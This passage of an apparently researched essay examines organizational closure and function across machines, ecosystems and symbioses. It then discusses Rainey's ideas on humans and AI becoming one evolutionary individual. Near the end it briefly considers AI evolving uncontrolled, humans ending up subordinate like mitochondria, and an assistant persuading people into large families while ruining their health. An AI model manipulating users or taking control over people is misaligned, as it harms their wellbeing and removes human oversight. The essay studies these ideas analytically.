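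Corti suggests that defenders might do better to stipulate the standard. For example, they could agree to judge parts by whether they help the system last. Whether a particular fuel pump does so would then be a matter of fact, but using that standard rather than passengers' safety would be a choice. The pump's function would therefore depend more on people's choices than the word "intrinsic" suggests.

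### Closure as a general model

Rider's main defence is that closure is better understood as a model than as a definition that one odd case can refute. The biologist Richard Levins argued in 1966 that a model can't be as general, realistic and precise as possible all at once. Rider thinks the theory of closure emphasizes generality, so investigators must add detail before applying it to a particular case.

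Montévil and the cancer researcher Ana Soto did this for breast tissue. They modelled cells growing in a three-dimensional culture, with five interacting layers of constraints. Each cell could push or pull on its neighbours, divide, move at random or die. Researchers can add or remove constraints in such a culture to see what each contributes.

This is a good reason for biologists to keep using the theory, but it doesn't settle whether a machine's functions are its own. Rider imagines a nation whose members direct one another by radio to build infrastructure they all rely on. If communication broke down, the faulty buildings wouldn't be tumours, but that wouldn't discredit a model that treats tumours as failures of coordination in tissue. But the example leaves open whether the nation really is a closed system. An engineer can usefully model traffic as a fluid without showing that it is one.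 Rider also accepts that the theory is meant to describe how living things are really organized, and for that purpose counterexamples do matter.

### A part that only passes help along

An invented example with five parts shows how the boundary can go wrong even when everyone agrees on the arrows:

A ⇄ B → X → C ⇄ D

Suppose A and B maintain each other, and so do C and D. B also maintains X, which helps to maintain C. For instance, A might be a company and B its repair crew. X might be a water pump that the crew services free of charge in a distant village, where C is the clinic and D is its nurses.

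Every part has an arrow coming in and an arrow going out, so the five meet the bare definition of closure. But nothing the pump does affects the company or its crew, even indirectly. Brown and Vittadello prove that in a connected network that meets the bare definition, each part either belongs to a loop or lies on a path from one loop to another, as X does.

A stricter rule would require a path along the arrows from every part to every other. Mathematicians call the largest sets that meet this rule strongly connected components. In the example, these are A with B, C with D, and X alone. X is outside both closed pairs, so it has no intrinsic function in either. *Autocatalysis and Boundary Stability in Chemical Reaction Systems* (2026) notes that each part of the network belongs to exactly one component. Once investigators have settled which arrows exist, they don't have to choose a boundary.

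But the result is only as reliable as the arrows. If the nurses sent the company even a small donation that helped keep it going, there would be an arrow from D to A, and all five parts would form one closed system.

The stricter rule is also a problem in biology, because a womb is in the same position as X. The mother's body maintains the womb, and the womb helps build a child, but the child needn't do anything to maintain the mother's body. A defender can avoid this problem by letting the points stand for kinds of thing instead of individuals. Mothers maintain wombs, wombs help build children, and some of the children become mothers, which completes the loop.

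### Whether the original definition excludes X

Montévil and Mossio (2015), in *Biological organisation as closure of constraints*, distinguish two grades of closure. A set that meets the bare definition has overall closure. It has strict closure if it also cannot be split into two closed sets. They added this condition so that the definition picks out one system, not two independent ones.

The condition works for A, B, C and D without X, since they split into two closed pairs. Once X is included, no such split is possible, because X needs B to maintain it and C to benefit from it, B needs A, and C needs D to support. Taken literally, the definition therefore counts all five as one strictly closed system.

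The condition can also exclude a set that ought to qualify. If we remove X and add arrows from B to C and from D to A, every part supports every other, directly or through other parts, but the set still splits into two closed pairs and so fails the condition.

Elsewhere Montévil and Mossio come closer to the stricter rule. They say the heart and lungs depend on each other but don't have closure by themselves, because closure belongs to the set of all mutually dependent parts. If this means that every part must depend on every other, directly or indirectly, it excludes X. But their formal definition doesn't include that requirement.

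Brown and Vittadello exclude X differently, by calling a network strictly closed only if it contains no smaller closed network. They prove that such a network must be a single ring. This definition is too narrow for the model town, where the power station belongs to more than one loop, and for a cell, where many constraints depend on the same membrane.

### How far a machine's system extends

Under the rule that requires a path between every two parts, the closed system containing a repair van's fuel pump is probably very large. The pump factory needs machine tools, steel and electricity. The steelworks needs electricity too, and the power company's crews drive vans with fuel pumps. Any supplier that depends on something already in the system, even indirectly, joins it, along with the rest of the supplier's own closed system. One supporting link in each direction is enough to merge two large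 networks.

The result may include much of the economy, along with the farms and hospitals that keep its workers alive. It excludes the statue in the town square, which people maintain even though it supports nothing, and the sun, which supplies energy but receives no upkeep.

Workers' bodies are a difficult case because they both depend on the economy and help to maintain it. The rule puts them inside the larger system and draws no separate boundary around each body. Montévil and Mossio recognize this problem for organisms that rely on one another, and they respond partly by requiring direct dependence. In their example, some members of a group hunt and others cook. Hunting helps to maintain the group only through later steps such as cooking, so they presume that the dependence is indirect and that the group has only overall closure. Much of an economy might fail this requirement for the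 same reason, since a repair crew's wages sustain no one's body until someone buys food with them.

But whether a dependence is direct can depend on how it is described. Montévil and Mossio allow investigators to group constraints that act one after another along a chain, when that is relevant. If hunting and cooking count as one activity of providing meals, the dependence looks direct. Dropping the requirement of directness also creates a problem, as critics point out, because anything in a cell's surroundings that the cell helps to maintain could then have a function for the cell, however indirectly it helps the cell in return.

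Montévil and Mossio also propose measuring a "tendency to closure". An investigator starts with a small volume inside one cell and enlarges it, counting the dependencies between constraints it contains. The count should rise quickly within the cell, level off at its edge, and rise again when the volume reaches another cell. Two cells that depend on each other would then appear as two dense clusters within one closed system.

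This is a promising way to keep organisms distinct within an economy. A worker's body would stand out sharply because it contains an enormous number of parts that maintain one another, whereas the parts of a fuel pump do almost nothing of the kind, so the pump probably wouldn't. Nicholson's contrast between organisms and machines could then still hold as a difference in density, even if both belong to the same closed system. But counting by volume works less well for the economy as a whole, since a power station may depend on an office hundreds of kilometres away.

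### How to test a boundary

Engineers often draw a system's boundary according to its purpose. In *Treating socio-technical systems as engineering systems*, Kroes, Franssen and colleagues (2004) count as part of a system anything that it needs for its intended function and that somebody can design. By this rule, civil aviation includes pilots and legal institutions as well as aircraft. The rule is practical, but it can't show that a part has a function independent of anyone's purposes. Kroes and colleagues ask whose purposes should count when many people are involved.

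A boundary based on upkeep has to be tested differently, by withdrawing a part and seeing what fails. Brown and Vittadello use a strict version of this test, in which one process enables another only if the second wouldn't occur without it. That is too strict for identifying functions, since eyes have a function even though blind people survive. A better test is how much worse the rest of the system would maintain itself without the part, after people or other parts had adjusted. If one steelworks closed, the pump factory might pay more for a month and then find another supplier. If every steelworks closed, the factory would have to stop making pumps or redesign them.

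An investigator can use the strength of these effects to test whether a boundary is arbitrary, by ignoring all links weaker than some threshold and looking for the closed systems that remain. The boundary reflects a real difference between strong and weak dependence if the same parts stay together over a wide range of thresholds, but it is arbitrary if a slight change in the threshold adds or removes half the economy.

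The answer also depends on the period considered. Brown and Vittadello observe that if a chemical network has stored plenty of a molecule, the reaction that makes it may stop without affecting the reactions that use it. Similarly, with a warehouse full of fuel pumps, van repairs can continue after the factory stops making pumps. Over a week, a van may need no repairs. Over five years it may need a mechanic and the warehouse, and over thirty years its replacements will need a factory and suppliers. The period should therefore be long enough for the relevant parts to wear out and need replacing. Once an investigator has stated the period, whether the van depends on the factory is a factual question.

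The withdrawal test also counts harm, which the arrows leave out. A slot machine may help maintain the wider economy by paying a mechanic who also repairs water pumps, but it may do more damage by ruining customers who work at the waterworks. If the economy would maintain itself better without the machine, the machine has no function there on this test, even though an arrow leads from it to the mechanic. Panic attacks also fail the test if the body does better without them, while the ability to react quickly to real danger passes.

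## Ecosystems and symbioses as closed systems with unlike parts

A closed system that includes a repair van has to combine steel, mechanics and wages, which have little in common. Ecosystems and symbioses are a closer precedent for this mixture than a body, whose cells nearly all carry the same genes. Their members belong to different species, many can live apart, and they often rely on things that aren't alive. If biologists have good reason to find closure there, then unlike parts don't prevent people and machines from forming a closed system.

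### Spiders in a bromeliad

Nei Nunes-Neto, Alvaro Moreno and Charbel El-Hani extended the organizational account to ecosystems in 2014. On their theory, organisms have an ecological function if they constrain the flow of matter and energy through an ecosystem and belong to a set of such constraints that maintain one another.

In *Function and normativity in social-ecological systems*, Nunes-Neto, Saborido and colleagues (2016) illustrate the theory by following carbon through three groups of organisms. Plants take carbon dioxide from the air and build the carbon into their tissues. Herbivores eat some of the plants and build the carbon into their bodies. Decomposers, such as fungi and bacteria, break down the dead plants and animals and release nutrients that the plants need. Each group channels the carbon and depends on at least one of the others.

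Plants make leaves out of the carbon they fix, but a leaf still counts as a constraint because it hardly changes in the seconds it takes to fix a molecule of carbon dioxide. Including the herbivores is harder to justify, because decomposers can live on fallen leaves as well as on the herbivores' dung and carcasses. A defender has to show that the rest of the system would do worse without the herbivores.

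The main example from 2014 is small enough to check this way. Many bromeliads, tropical relatives of the pineapple, have overlapping leaves that hold a pool of rainwater. Spiders on the plant eat small insects, and nitrogen from their droppings and leftovers falls into the pool. The plant absorbs the nitrogen and grows, which gives the spiders somewhere to live and hunt. Ecologists have also found that predators in bromeliads help keep nitrogen there by eating insects that would otherwise grow up and fly away with it. So the plant would probably get less nitrogen without its predators, and the spiders would lose their home without the plant.

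Other animals can move into the bromeliad too, so one kind of spider may feed a plant that then shelters its rivals. Defenders of the theory accept that a general contribution to an ecosystem isn't enough to count as a function, and require a species to have a more specific effect on the conditions it depends on. Another solution would be to assign the function to predators as a group, whichever species is present. A power station raises the same problem, because its earnings support a utility office that would just as readily buy electricity from someone else.

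### Ecosystems with open borders

Critics object that few ecosystems resemble a bromeliad. Many ecologists now think that the mix of species in a place depends heavily on chance arrivals and local extinctions, whereas ecologists once expected populations to regulate one another and settle into a balance. If a forest's species change too often, they may not stay together long enough to maintain one another, and closure would be rare in anything much larger than a single plant.

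Defenders reply that how species came to live together doesn't determine what they do for one another afterwards. They also point out that closure doesn't require self-sufficiency, and suggest looking for closure in clusters of closely connected species. In 2007, Jens Olesen and other ecologists analysed 51 networks of plants and the animals that visit their flowers, with almost 10,000 species in all. They found distinct clusters in 29 networks, including all those with more than 150 species. The clusters averaged 32 species, and about 60% of the links in these 29 networks joined species in the same cluster.

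These clusters are a good place to look for closure, but they don't establish it. Some bees bite through the base of a flower and take the nectar without pollinating the plant, so a visit doesn't prove that either species maintains the other. The results do weaken the claim that only tiny systems could qualify, because the large networks divided most reliably into clusters.

Clark (2025), in *Why the Liberality Criterion Is Dysfunctional for Theories of Ecological Function*, tests the theory with two imaginary islands. Species A, B and C form a closed system on the first. Members of species T keep arriving from the second island and help to maintain that system, but T would die out on the first island without new arrivals. The population of T on the second island gets nothing back. Either that population has no function for the first island, which Clark finds doubtful if the first island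 depends on it, or the closed system has to include both islands. If it includes both, even members of T that never leave the second island would have a function for the first.

The first option is less awkward than Clark suggests. Oxygen is useful to an animal without having a function for it, and the distant population of T could be useful to the first island in the same way.

Clark concludes that ecologists should judge a theory of function by how well it helps them understand a complex system, even if it doesn't precisely separate functions from everything else. That is reasonable advice for choosing a model of an island but, like Rider's defence of closure as a model, it doesn't settle whether a fuel pump has an intrinsic function.

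Odenbaugh (2019), in *Functions in Ecosystem Ecology*, thinks the organizational account has serious problems when applied to ecosystems, and defends a version of the causal-role theory. One disagreement concerns nonliving things. Plants can't use nitrogen gas directly, but lightning, volcanoes and certain bacteria convert it into forms they can use. Clark reports that Odenbaugh assigns functions to all three. On the organizational account, only the bacteria can have this function, because the forest helps to maintain its bacteria but does nothing to maintain volcanoes.

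The 2014 theory covered only living things and their traits. In 2020, El-Hani and Nunes-Neto revised it to include non-living things that organisms control and that act as constraints in turn. Supporters of this view often use fire as an example. Some plants burn easily and regrow well afterwards, so they and the fires help to maintain each other. A single fire is too brief to constrain regrowth that takes decades, but a pattern of burning can last for centuries. The revision matters for machines because it allows a closed system to include parts that don't live, grow or repair themselves.

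### An orchard with farmers in it

Nunes-Neto and colleagues bring people into the system as well. They describe apple growing in the Chapada Diamantina region of Brazil, where orchards lie near a national park:

- Apple trees provide flowers for wild bees.
- The bees pollinate the flowers, so the trees bear fruit, some of which rots and feeds organisms in the soil.
- The soil organisms release nutrients that the trees take up.

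Farmers regulate this loop by planting and tending the trees. Laws and public banks regulate the farmers, for instance when a bank lends for one kind of farming rather than another. Domesticated apple varieties also depend on people, because a tree grown from a pip won't be the same variety as its parent, so growers have to graft cuttings to keep a variety going. Nunes-Neto and colleagues add that these trees can't reproduce without people, which is slightly too strong, because a pip can grow into a tree.

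The orchard therefore has two kinds of standard, which Nunes-Neto and colleagues call natural and social norms. The bees meet the natural norm if they help keep the ecological loop going, and the social norm if they pollinate as many flowers as the farmer needs. In a poor year, their pollination might produce enough fruit to feed the soil but too little for the farmer to earn a living.

Part of the social norm is a condition for maintaining the larger system, even though the norm comes from what the farmer wants and so seems to make the bees' function extrinsic. If the farmer went bankrupt, nobody would graft new trees, and the orchard would eventually disappear. The part of the norm that only increases the farmer's profits is not such a condition. Nunes-Neto and colleagues warn that pursuing social norms can destroy the system those norms depend on, as when farming practices harm wild bees.

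They mention robot bees only to say that technology alone won't solve the environmental crisis, but the idea is a useful test. A robot could pollinate the trees as a wild bee does. The farmer could use income from the apples to repair it, so the robot could belong to a closed system that included the farmer and a workshop. But a wild bee turns nectar and pollen into wings, muscles and eggs, whereas an apple flower contains nothing that would mend a robot.

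### Aphids and Buchnera

Partners in a symbiosis can depend on each other far more than the species in a bromeliad do. Aphids feed on plant sap, which contains plenty of sugar but very little of the essential amino acids, the components of protein that animals can't make. A bacterium called Buchnera makes these amino acids for the aphid. It lives inside special cells in the aphid's body, and mothers pass it to their young before birth. The partnership is well over 100 million years old.

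The aphid feeds the bacteria in return, partly by supplying amino acids that Buchnera can't make. The two also make some compounds jointly. In pea aphids, Buchnera carries out most of the steps in making the amino acid leucine but lacks the enzyme for the last step, which the aphid's cells carry out.

The main chromosome of the pea aphid's Buchnera, sequenced in 2000, has about 641,000 base pairs. Its relative *E. coli*, a common gut bacterium, has about 4.6 million. Buchnera has kept genes for making the amino acids its host needs, but it has lost genes for making many other amino acids, for regulating its own activity, and for making phospholipids, the main material of cell membranes. Nobody has grown it for long outside an aphid.

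Biologists can test the aphid's dependence on the bacteria by killing them with antibiotics. The insects don't die at once, but they grow slowly, stay small and produce few or no young. Aphids and Buchnera therefore meet all three conditions set out in 2009. Each helps to maintain the other, and they do different jobs. No engineer designed the partnership.

Buchnera also shows that self-maintenance in a symbiosis is a matter of degree. It still copies its own DNA and builds proteins with its own ribosomes, but it needs its host's help to make a membrane. Mitochondria, which supply most of the energy in our cells, also descend from free-living bacteria and have lost even more of their independence.

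### Gut bacteria and the dispute over holobionts

Biologists call a host together with its microbes a holobiont. The word applies both to an aphid with its Buchnera and to a person with trillions of gut bacteria, but most human gut bacteria have much looser ties to their host than Buchnera has. Many can pass from one person to another. After a course of antibiotics, bacteria usually recolonize a healthy person's gut, sometimes with different strains.

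Some of these bacteria help maintain the body. They ferment fibre that people can't digest, and one of the products, butyrate, is the main fuel for the cells lining the colon. Those cells help maintain the gut in which the bacteria live. But mice raised without any microbes can survive and breed, although they need extra vitamins and have poorly developed immune systems. Other bacteria may just eat leftovers without affecting the host. Like the statue in the town square, they would then benefit from the system without helping to maintain it.

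Scott Gilbert, Jan Sapp and Alfred Tauber argued in 2012 that animals have never been individuals in the traditional sense, because microbes take part in their development, digestion and immunity. Angela Douglas and John Werren replied in 2016 that biologists should usually treat a host and its microbes as an ecological community. Their view allows for microbes that harm or help the host and for partners that come and go.

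The evidence on upkeep doesn't support one answer for all holobionts. Aphids and Buchnera clearly maintain each other. A person and all their gut microbes do not maintain each other as a group, though a person and the bacteria that make butyrate may. "Community" is therefore the more accurate description for most of the human gut.

A group can pass that test without being an organism. Defenders of ecological functions stress that ecosystems can have closure even though they usually lack an organism's ability to act and regulate itself as a unit. By the same reasoning, someone could argue that people and machines form a closed system without claiming that a town or an economy is alive.

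### Working for another organism's ends

When Buchnera makes leucine for an aphid, it contributes to something beyond its own survival. Holt uses relations like this to challenge the view that all purposes in biology are intrinsic, because organisms also seem to work for ends outside themselves. Holt draws on John Dupré and Maureen O'Malley's view that living systems are collaborative. They count competition and parasitism as collaboration, as well as cooperation.

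When a gall wasp lays an egg in an oak, the surrounding tissue swells into a gall, a chamber that feeds and shelters the larva. The wasp does nothing to maintain the oak in return, so the two don't form a closed system. In Holt's terms, the gall has an extrinsic purpose, because it serves an end outside the tree.

Holt argues that this still differs from the extrinsic purpose of an artifact, because the relations between organisms are cooperative or competitive. The oak makes leaves and wood that keep it alive, and the wasp diverts some of that activity. A fuel pump does nothing to maintain itself, so it has no comparable activity for a driver to divert and can't cooperate or compete with the driver.

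The distinction between intrinsic and extrinsic functions is helpful, but it doesn't exclude cooperative partners from a closed system. Making leucine has an extrinsic function if the system is Buchnera alone, because it serves the aphid, but an intrinsic one if the system includes both Buchnera and the aphid. Holt concludes that organizational theories are too restrictive, and that organisms and machines have functions in more similar ways than defenders of those theories claim.

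### Soil, shells and dead wood

Logan's comparison of technology to an obligate symbiont is a poor one. The symbiotic bacterium Buchnera has lost most of its genes but still builds its own proteins and divides in two, whereas a fuel pump does no part of its own upkeep. If people and machines form a closed system, the people are like the living partners in a symbiosis, but we need a different comparison for the machines.

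Oyster reefs are one example. Young oysters need something hard to settle on, and on a muddy seabed that is often the shell of another oyster. Waves and burrowing animals wear the shells away, and the shells can't repair themselves. But they keep young oysters out of the mud, and those oysters grow shells that replace the old ones. Where fishers removed the shells along with the oysters, reefs shrank, so restoration crews now put empty shells back into the sea.

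Soil works in a similar way. Roots, fungi and worms make and maintain its pores. The pores channel rainwater and hold some of it for the plants, whose roots and dead leaves sustain the fungi and worms. The soil of the southern Great Plains in the United States depended on the grass it supported. When farmers ploughed up the grassland and drought followed in the 1930s, the wind carried off vast amounts of topsoil.

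Trees can also have a function after they die. In the coastal spruce and hemlock forests of Oregon and Washington, more than nine in ten tree seedlings grow on logs, which cover only about a tenth of the ground. The logs raise the seedlings above the moss and ferns that would smother them. A log rots long before its seedlings are full-grown, but the forest keeps producing new logs.

Shells, soil and logs can therefore meet the same conditions as a machine in a closed economy. They act as constraints and help to maintain the living things that replace them. Like the power station, they have no good of their own.

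The main remaining difference is how people and oysters produce their non-living parts. An oyster grows its shell from minerals in seawater, but people have to manufacture a fuel pump. A reef can therefore replace its shells using little more than oysters and seawater, while the system that replaces fuel pumps has to include much of an industrial economy.

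## When people and machines would count as one evolutionary individual

Aphids and Buchnera bacteria maintain each other but remain separate organisms. In a much older symbiosis, the partners became a single organism. About two billion years ago, a bacterium began living inside an archaeon, a microbe from a separate branch of life. The bacterium's descendants became mitochondria, and the partnership became the complex cell that makes up animals, plants and fungi. As Rao (2026) explains in *Our Eukaryotic Moment*, biologists still don't know whether the bacterium arrived early or joined a cell that was already fairly complex.

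The ancestors of mitochondria and of their host cells could each live and reproduce alone. Now a mitochondrion divides only inside a cell, and a dividing cell passes mitochondria to both daughter cells. Human mitochondria have kept just 37 genes, while the nucleus holds the genes for nearly all of the thousand or so proteins they need.

Biologists speak of a transition in individuality when separate reproducers become parts of one new unit that selection acts on. John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry listed eight major evolutionary transitions in 1995. They noted that entities that had replicated independently before a transition could replicate only as part of a larger unit after it. But *A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life* points out that one item on their list, the origin of human language, doesn't fit this description. Language changed how people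 pass on information without merging them into a larger unit. AI could likewise change human evolution a great deal without producing a new individual.

### What selection on a whole requires

The evolutionary biologist Paul Rainey has applied this theory to people and AI. Rainey (2023), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, requires three things before natural selection can act on a composite as a unit:

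1. Variation: the composites differ from one another.
2. Reproduction: composites leave offspring composites, and some leave more than others because of their differences.
3. Inheritance: the offspring resemble their parents in the features that made the difference.

Honeybee colonies meet these conditions. Colonies differ from one another, they found new colonies, and a new colony resembles the old one because its bees descend from the same queen.

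Mutual dependence is not one of the criteria for an evolutionary individual. A city's bakers and electricians may be unable to manage without each other, but the city doesn't produce offspring that resemble it. The ecologist Yohay Carmel identified six transitions in human history, ending tentatively with a single global network, and judged societies by their size, their specialization and how far their members could survive apart. In *Major transitions in sociocultural evolution*, Nejad Kourki (2025) agrees that people have become harder to separate, but objects that this doesn't make their societies reproduce.

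Societies can still outcompete one another by growing faster or lasting longer, but Daniel McShea, whose argument Nejad Kourki adopts, distinguishes growth and persistence from reproduction. One clone of aspens may spread across a hillside faster than another, and a microbe may outlast its rivals by lying dormant. But only reproduction creates many slightly different offspring for selection to act on, so McShea thinks that only reproduction leads to complex adaptations. He thinks societies mostly spread rather than reproduce, though he admits that this is an impression and that nobody has the data to compare their reproduction rates with those of organisms.

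### Reproduction imposed from outside

These conditions make it hard to explain how any group starts to reproduce. Selection among groups could explain such a complicated ability, but only if the groups already reproduce. Rainey proposes ecological scaffolding, in which outside structures or customs impose reproduction on a group that can't yet reproduce on its own.

Rainey imagines a pond in which microbes have used up most of the oxygen. Cells grow better at the surface, but they need something to hold on to, and scattered reeds provide it. One cell settles on each reed and multiplies into a mat. When the mat grows too heavy, it collapses, and a cell from another mat colonizes the empty reed. The cells have no ability to form organisms, yet each new mat has a parent mat that it resembles. Long-lasting mats get more chances to colonize reeds, so selection can favour cells that grow slowly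 and make more glue.

Rainey reports an experiment of this kind by Dave Rogers and Ellen McConnell. They put equal numbers of two strains of a bacterium, one glowing red and the other green, into each of 60 small wells, so that each community looked yellow. Every 48 hours they discarded the 30 communities furthest from yellow. They took two samples of about 100 cells from each of the others and used them to start 60 new communities. After 35 rounds the communities were still close to yellow. When the researchers chose the parent communities at random, the green strain took over because it grew faster.

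The experiment shows that imposed reproduction can let selection among communities overcome selection within them, but not that the communities learned to reproduce their colour unaided. Chance alone would often give the offspring of a perfectly yellow parent an uneven sample of cells, such as 42 green and 58 red. In a mathematical model, the strains evolved interactions that corrected such errors, and offspring kept resembling their parents after the modellers removed the scaffold. Rainey expects real communities to do the same.

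### An assistant handed from parent to child

Rainey doubts that scaffolding could ever turn human societies into individuals. Someone would have to assign people to groups, forbid them to move or have children outside the group, and split the successful groups in two. People would have strong reasons to break these rules, so the arrangement would last only while someone enforced it.

A partnership between a person and an AI device would be much easier to arrange, because the person already reproduces. Rainey's argument runs as follows:

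1. People vary, reproduce and pass on traits.
2. Their devices influence their health, choice of partner and other decisions, and so how many children they have.
3. Devices that learn from their users come to differ from one another.
4. Suppose a law required everyone to have such a device and to copy its contents to a new device for each child.
5. Pairs of people and devices would then vary, reproduce and inherit, so selection could act on the pairs.
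6. Selection would favour pairs that worked well together, making each partner more dependent on the other.
7. In time the partnership would no longer need the law.

The child must inherit whatever in the software affected the number of children, but need not inherit the parent's handset. Suppose users of one assistant average 2.2 children, users of another average 2.0, and every child receives a copy of the mother's assistant. Starting from equal numbers, the first assistant would outnumber the second by about 2.6 to 1 after ten generations. If a company gave every child its latest model instead, the difference in family size would have no lasting effect on the assistants.

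Rainey observes that parents already hand down phones, apps and subscriptions. But most of what today's assistants can do comes from a model that the company supplies to all its users, and only a small part comes from a family's settings and message history. Rainey also warns that a state or religious group could tamper with what parents pass on. Even without tampering, selection would favour assistants that led to more descendants, whether or not they made anyone happier.

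Rainey thinks copying from one parent would probably work best. His example is mitochondria, which most animals inherit only from their mothers. If they came from both parents, competition between the two sets could harm the offspring, and harmful mutations could spread.

Rainey calls such transitions "imminently realizable", but only the law could be realized soon. The bacterial experiment's 35 rounds took 70 days, whereas 35 human generations of 28 years would take 980 years. Devices could learn much faster and make people dependent on them within a lifetime, but people can depend on devices without inheriting them.

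Hammers also affect people's survival, and their designs change over time. Rainey thinks AI is different because it can learn from a user and respond immediately. Those abilities would speed up the process, but the three conditions don't require them. If every family had to copy its own hammer for each child, and differences between hammers affected family size, selection could also act on each family together with its hammer. Rainey accepts that scaffolding could apply to people and objects in general.

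### Parts that a lineage makes for itself

The partners in the first complex cell came from separate lineages, but people made AI. In *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, Rainey (2026) considers transitions in which a lineage produces a component that later becomes part of a new individual.

Lineages often produce new things without forming new individuals. A cell may accidentally copy a gene, and the spare copy may evolve a different function, but it remains part of the cell. Tools and languages have changed which people survive and have children, but they still depend on people to keep them in use. Occasionally a product does evolve as a separate lineage, as did the cells of a tumour that began in one dog thousands of years ago and still spreads from dog to dog. Similar cancers infect Tasmanian devils and shellfish.

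The closest precedent comes from experiments with microbes. Mutant cells that arose within a simple group and exploited it became its means of reproduction, starting new groups much as eggs and sperm start new bodies. But these mutants could already divide, and none of Rainey's precedents involves a manufactured object becoming part of a new individual.

On Rainey's account, a tool becomes part of an evolutionary individual when parents reliably pass it to their offspring, so that organism and tool vary, reproduce and inherit as a whole. Being complicated or indispensable isn't enough. A beaver dam may shelter generations after its builders, but it usually remains part of the beavers' surroundings. Many discussions of AI apply a less strict test. Santa Fe Institute's *Could humans live symbiotically with AI?* reports on a September 2026 working group, part-funded by Google, whose co-organizer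 James Evans said that AI "in some sense becomes part of us". Rainey's test would also require people to reliably pass the AI to their offspring.

Rainey describes three routes by which people and AI might approach such a transition:

- **Persistent AI:** a system that doesn't reproduce changes the conditions in which people live and have children.
- **Replicating AI:** AI systems reproduce and evolve as separate lineages, then form partnerships with people.
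- **Inherited AI:** parents reliably pass AI on to their children, as in the 2023 scenario.

Rainey considers inherited AI the clearest candidate for an autogenic transition. Today's language models broadly fit the description of persistent AI. Developers retrain and update them, so improvements accumulate, but Rainey calls this "persistence without descent".

### A network without offspring

In their PNAS opinion piece *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?* (2025), Rainey and the evolutionary biologist Michael Hochberg had given persistent AI a larger role. They imagined a global AI system, "nonreplicating, yet unified in function", that learned from people while shaping their behaviour. *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025), from the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology, summarizes the possible result, in which people would provide reproduction and energy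 and AI would be the centre for information. It lists several early signs, including AI's influence on people's choice of partner and career, the feedback between training AI and using it, and people's growing reliance on AI for memory and decisions.

These are signs of mutual influence and dependence, which Nejad Kourki shows are not enough. If everyone shares one AI system, there is only one composite, so selection between composites cannot occur. Societies with different AI systems could compete, but probably by growing and spreading, as McShea thinks societies already do. Rainey largely concedes the point in a 2026 paper, which treats persistent AI as a scaffold that could help bring about selection on composites, but leaves it mostly outside full individuality until the composites themselves reproduce.

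Shi's *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration* (2026) responds to the PNAS piece with a separate question: when would a person and an AI system share one mind? Shi's scale runs from using AI as a tool to jointly maintaining memories that both partners can use and revise. Shi says nobody has established that such joint maintenance occurs. A pair could share one mind in this sense without having offspring.

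Hu-Bolz and Stovold (2025), in *Can We Tell if ChatGPT is a Parasite?*, use another test that doesn't require reproduction. They modelled a person, a chatbot and the person's surroundings as players in a game and measured the flow of information between them. By that measure, the modelled person and chatbot could form a single individual. This result comes from a model, and even the same result in real people would be evidence of close coupling, not of a shared lineage.

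### AI that reproduces separately

Researchers disagree about how close replicating AI is. Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Szathmáry have warned that AI capable of Darwinian evolution may soon emerge. Boudry agreed that its uncontrolled evolution would be dangerous but said they overstated how near it is. In *Reply to Boudry* (2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry begin by appealing to the precautionary principle. That principle may justify preparing for such AI, but it isn't evidence that such AI is near.

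They distinguish "breeder" settings, where people control which AI systems get copied, as farmers choose which cattle to breed, from "ecosystem" settings, where people lack that control. Rana and Singh (2026) point out in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* that regulators still lack a measurable threshold for deciding when a deployed system has become evolvable enough to need controls.

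Even if AI reproduced, its lineages might never merge with ours. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) models people and AI as two evolving populations. People can encourage helpful AI by choosing which systems to restore, but this takes effort. If everyone shares the benefits equally, selection favours people who leave the work to others, and the practice may die out. Passing AI assistants down within families might reduce this problem, since a family that looked after its own assistant would keep more of the benefit.

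Businesses could provide another route. Rainey notes that they vary and compete but don't ordinarily reproduce. If AI systems stored a firm's routines and knowledge, the owners could copy them to a new site and hire people to work there. Schönfeldt develops this idea in *A Major Evolutionary Transition in Individuality through Replicating Augmented Collective Intelligence Organisations* and suggests that such firms could bring about a transition unintentionally. But even if the firm reproduced, it would recruit workers for the new site, and their children needn't work for that firm or any descended from it. Because the workers would still reproduce independently of the firm, this wouldn't be a merger like the one that produced the complex cell.

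### Which partner would be in charge

The origin of the complex cell also suggests how such a merger could affect its members. The archaeon's side gave rise to the nucleus, which controls most of the cell's activity, while the bacterium became a supplier of energy. Rainey warns that people could end up in the position of mitochondria, because having created AI would give them no claim to control it. Hochberg calls such a change "neither anomalous nor necessarily threatening", since the parts lost some autonomy in past transitions but formed more complex and stable organisms. But people, unlike mitochondria, have a good of their own, so the stability of the whole is little reassurance.

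### Reproduction compared with closure

An economy might be organizationally closed without reproducing, as a mule is. It could replace all its machines and workers over a century and never give rise to a second economy. The communities of red and green bacteria reproduced as units but were not closed. Neither strain maintained the other, and the communities reproduced only because researchers supplied fresh wells and food and moved the cells. A family with an inherited assistant would likewise depend on chip factories and power stations that it did nothing to maintain.

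The two tests also support different claims about function. On the selected-effect theory, an inherited assistant's function would be whatever its earlier copies did that gave their users more descendants. On the organizational account, its function is what it does to maintain a system that maintains it. An assistant that persuaded people to have large families and then ruined their health might perform its selected function well while weakening the people who maintained it.

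Present human-AI systems come nearer to closure than to reproduction, as long as the system is an industrial economy and not one person with a chatbot. In such an economy, people and AI help maintain each other. People build, power and repair the data centres, and customers' payments for AI help fund that work. AI helps doctors diagnose patients, some of whom work in the industries that the data centres rely on. But the economy maintained itself without these models only a few years ago, so their contribution to its upkeep may still be small. One person and a chatbot are much further from closure, because the person doesn't make or repair the chips and the chatbot doesn't rebuild the person's body.

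The evidence for reproduction is weaker at either scale. No law or general custom gives children assistants copied from their parents' assistants, and nobody has shown that differences between assistants lead to lasting differences in numbers of descendants. *Cognition spaces* (2026) raises the possibility that pairs of people and AI could become a new unit of selection over long periods. According to the Max Planck Society's *When does a tool become part of an individual?* (2026), Rainey's 2026 paper sets out what researchers would have to observe to recognize such a transition, but doesn't predict one.

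## Corporations and bureaucracies as self-maintaining systems

Most firms never copy themselves, as Rainey notes, but some outlast everyone who works for them. If each employee of a waterworks has a one in ten chance of leaving each year, about a third of today's staff will still be there in ten years, and about 4% in thirty. The waterworks keeps running because managers recruit successors and experienced workers train them. Its debts and contracts remain in force because the law still treats it as the same company.

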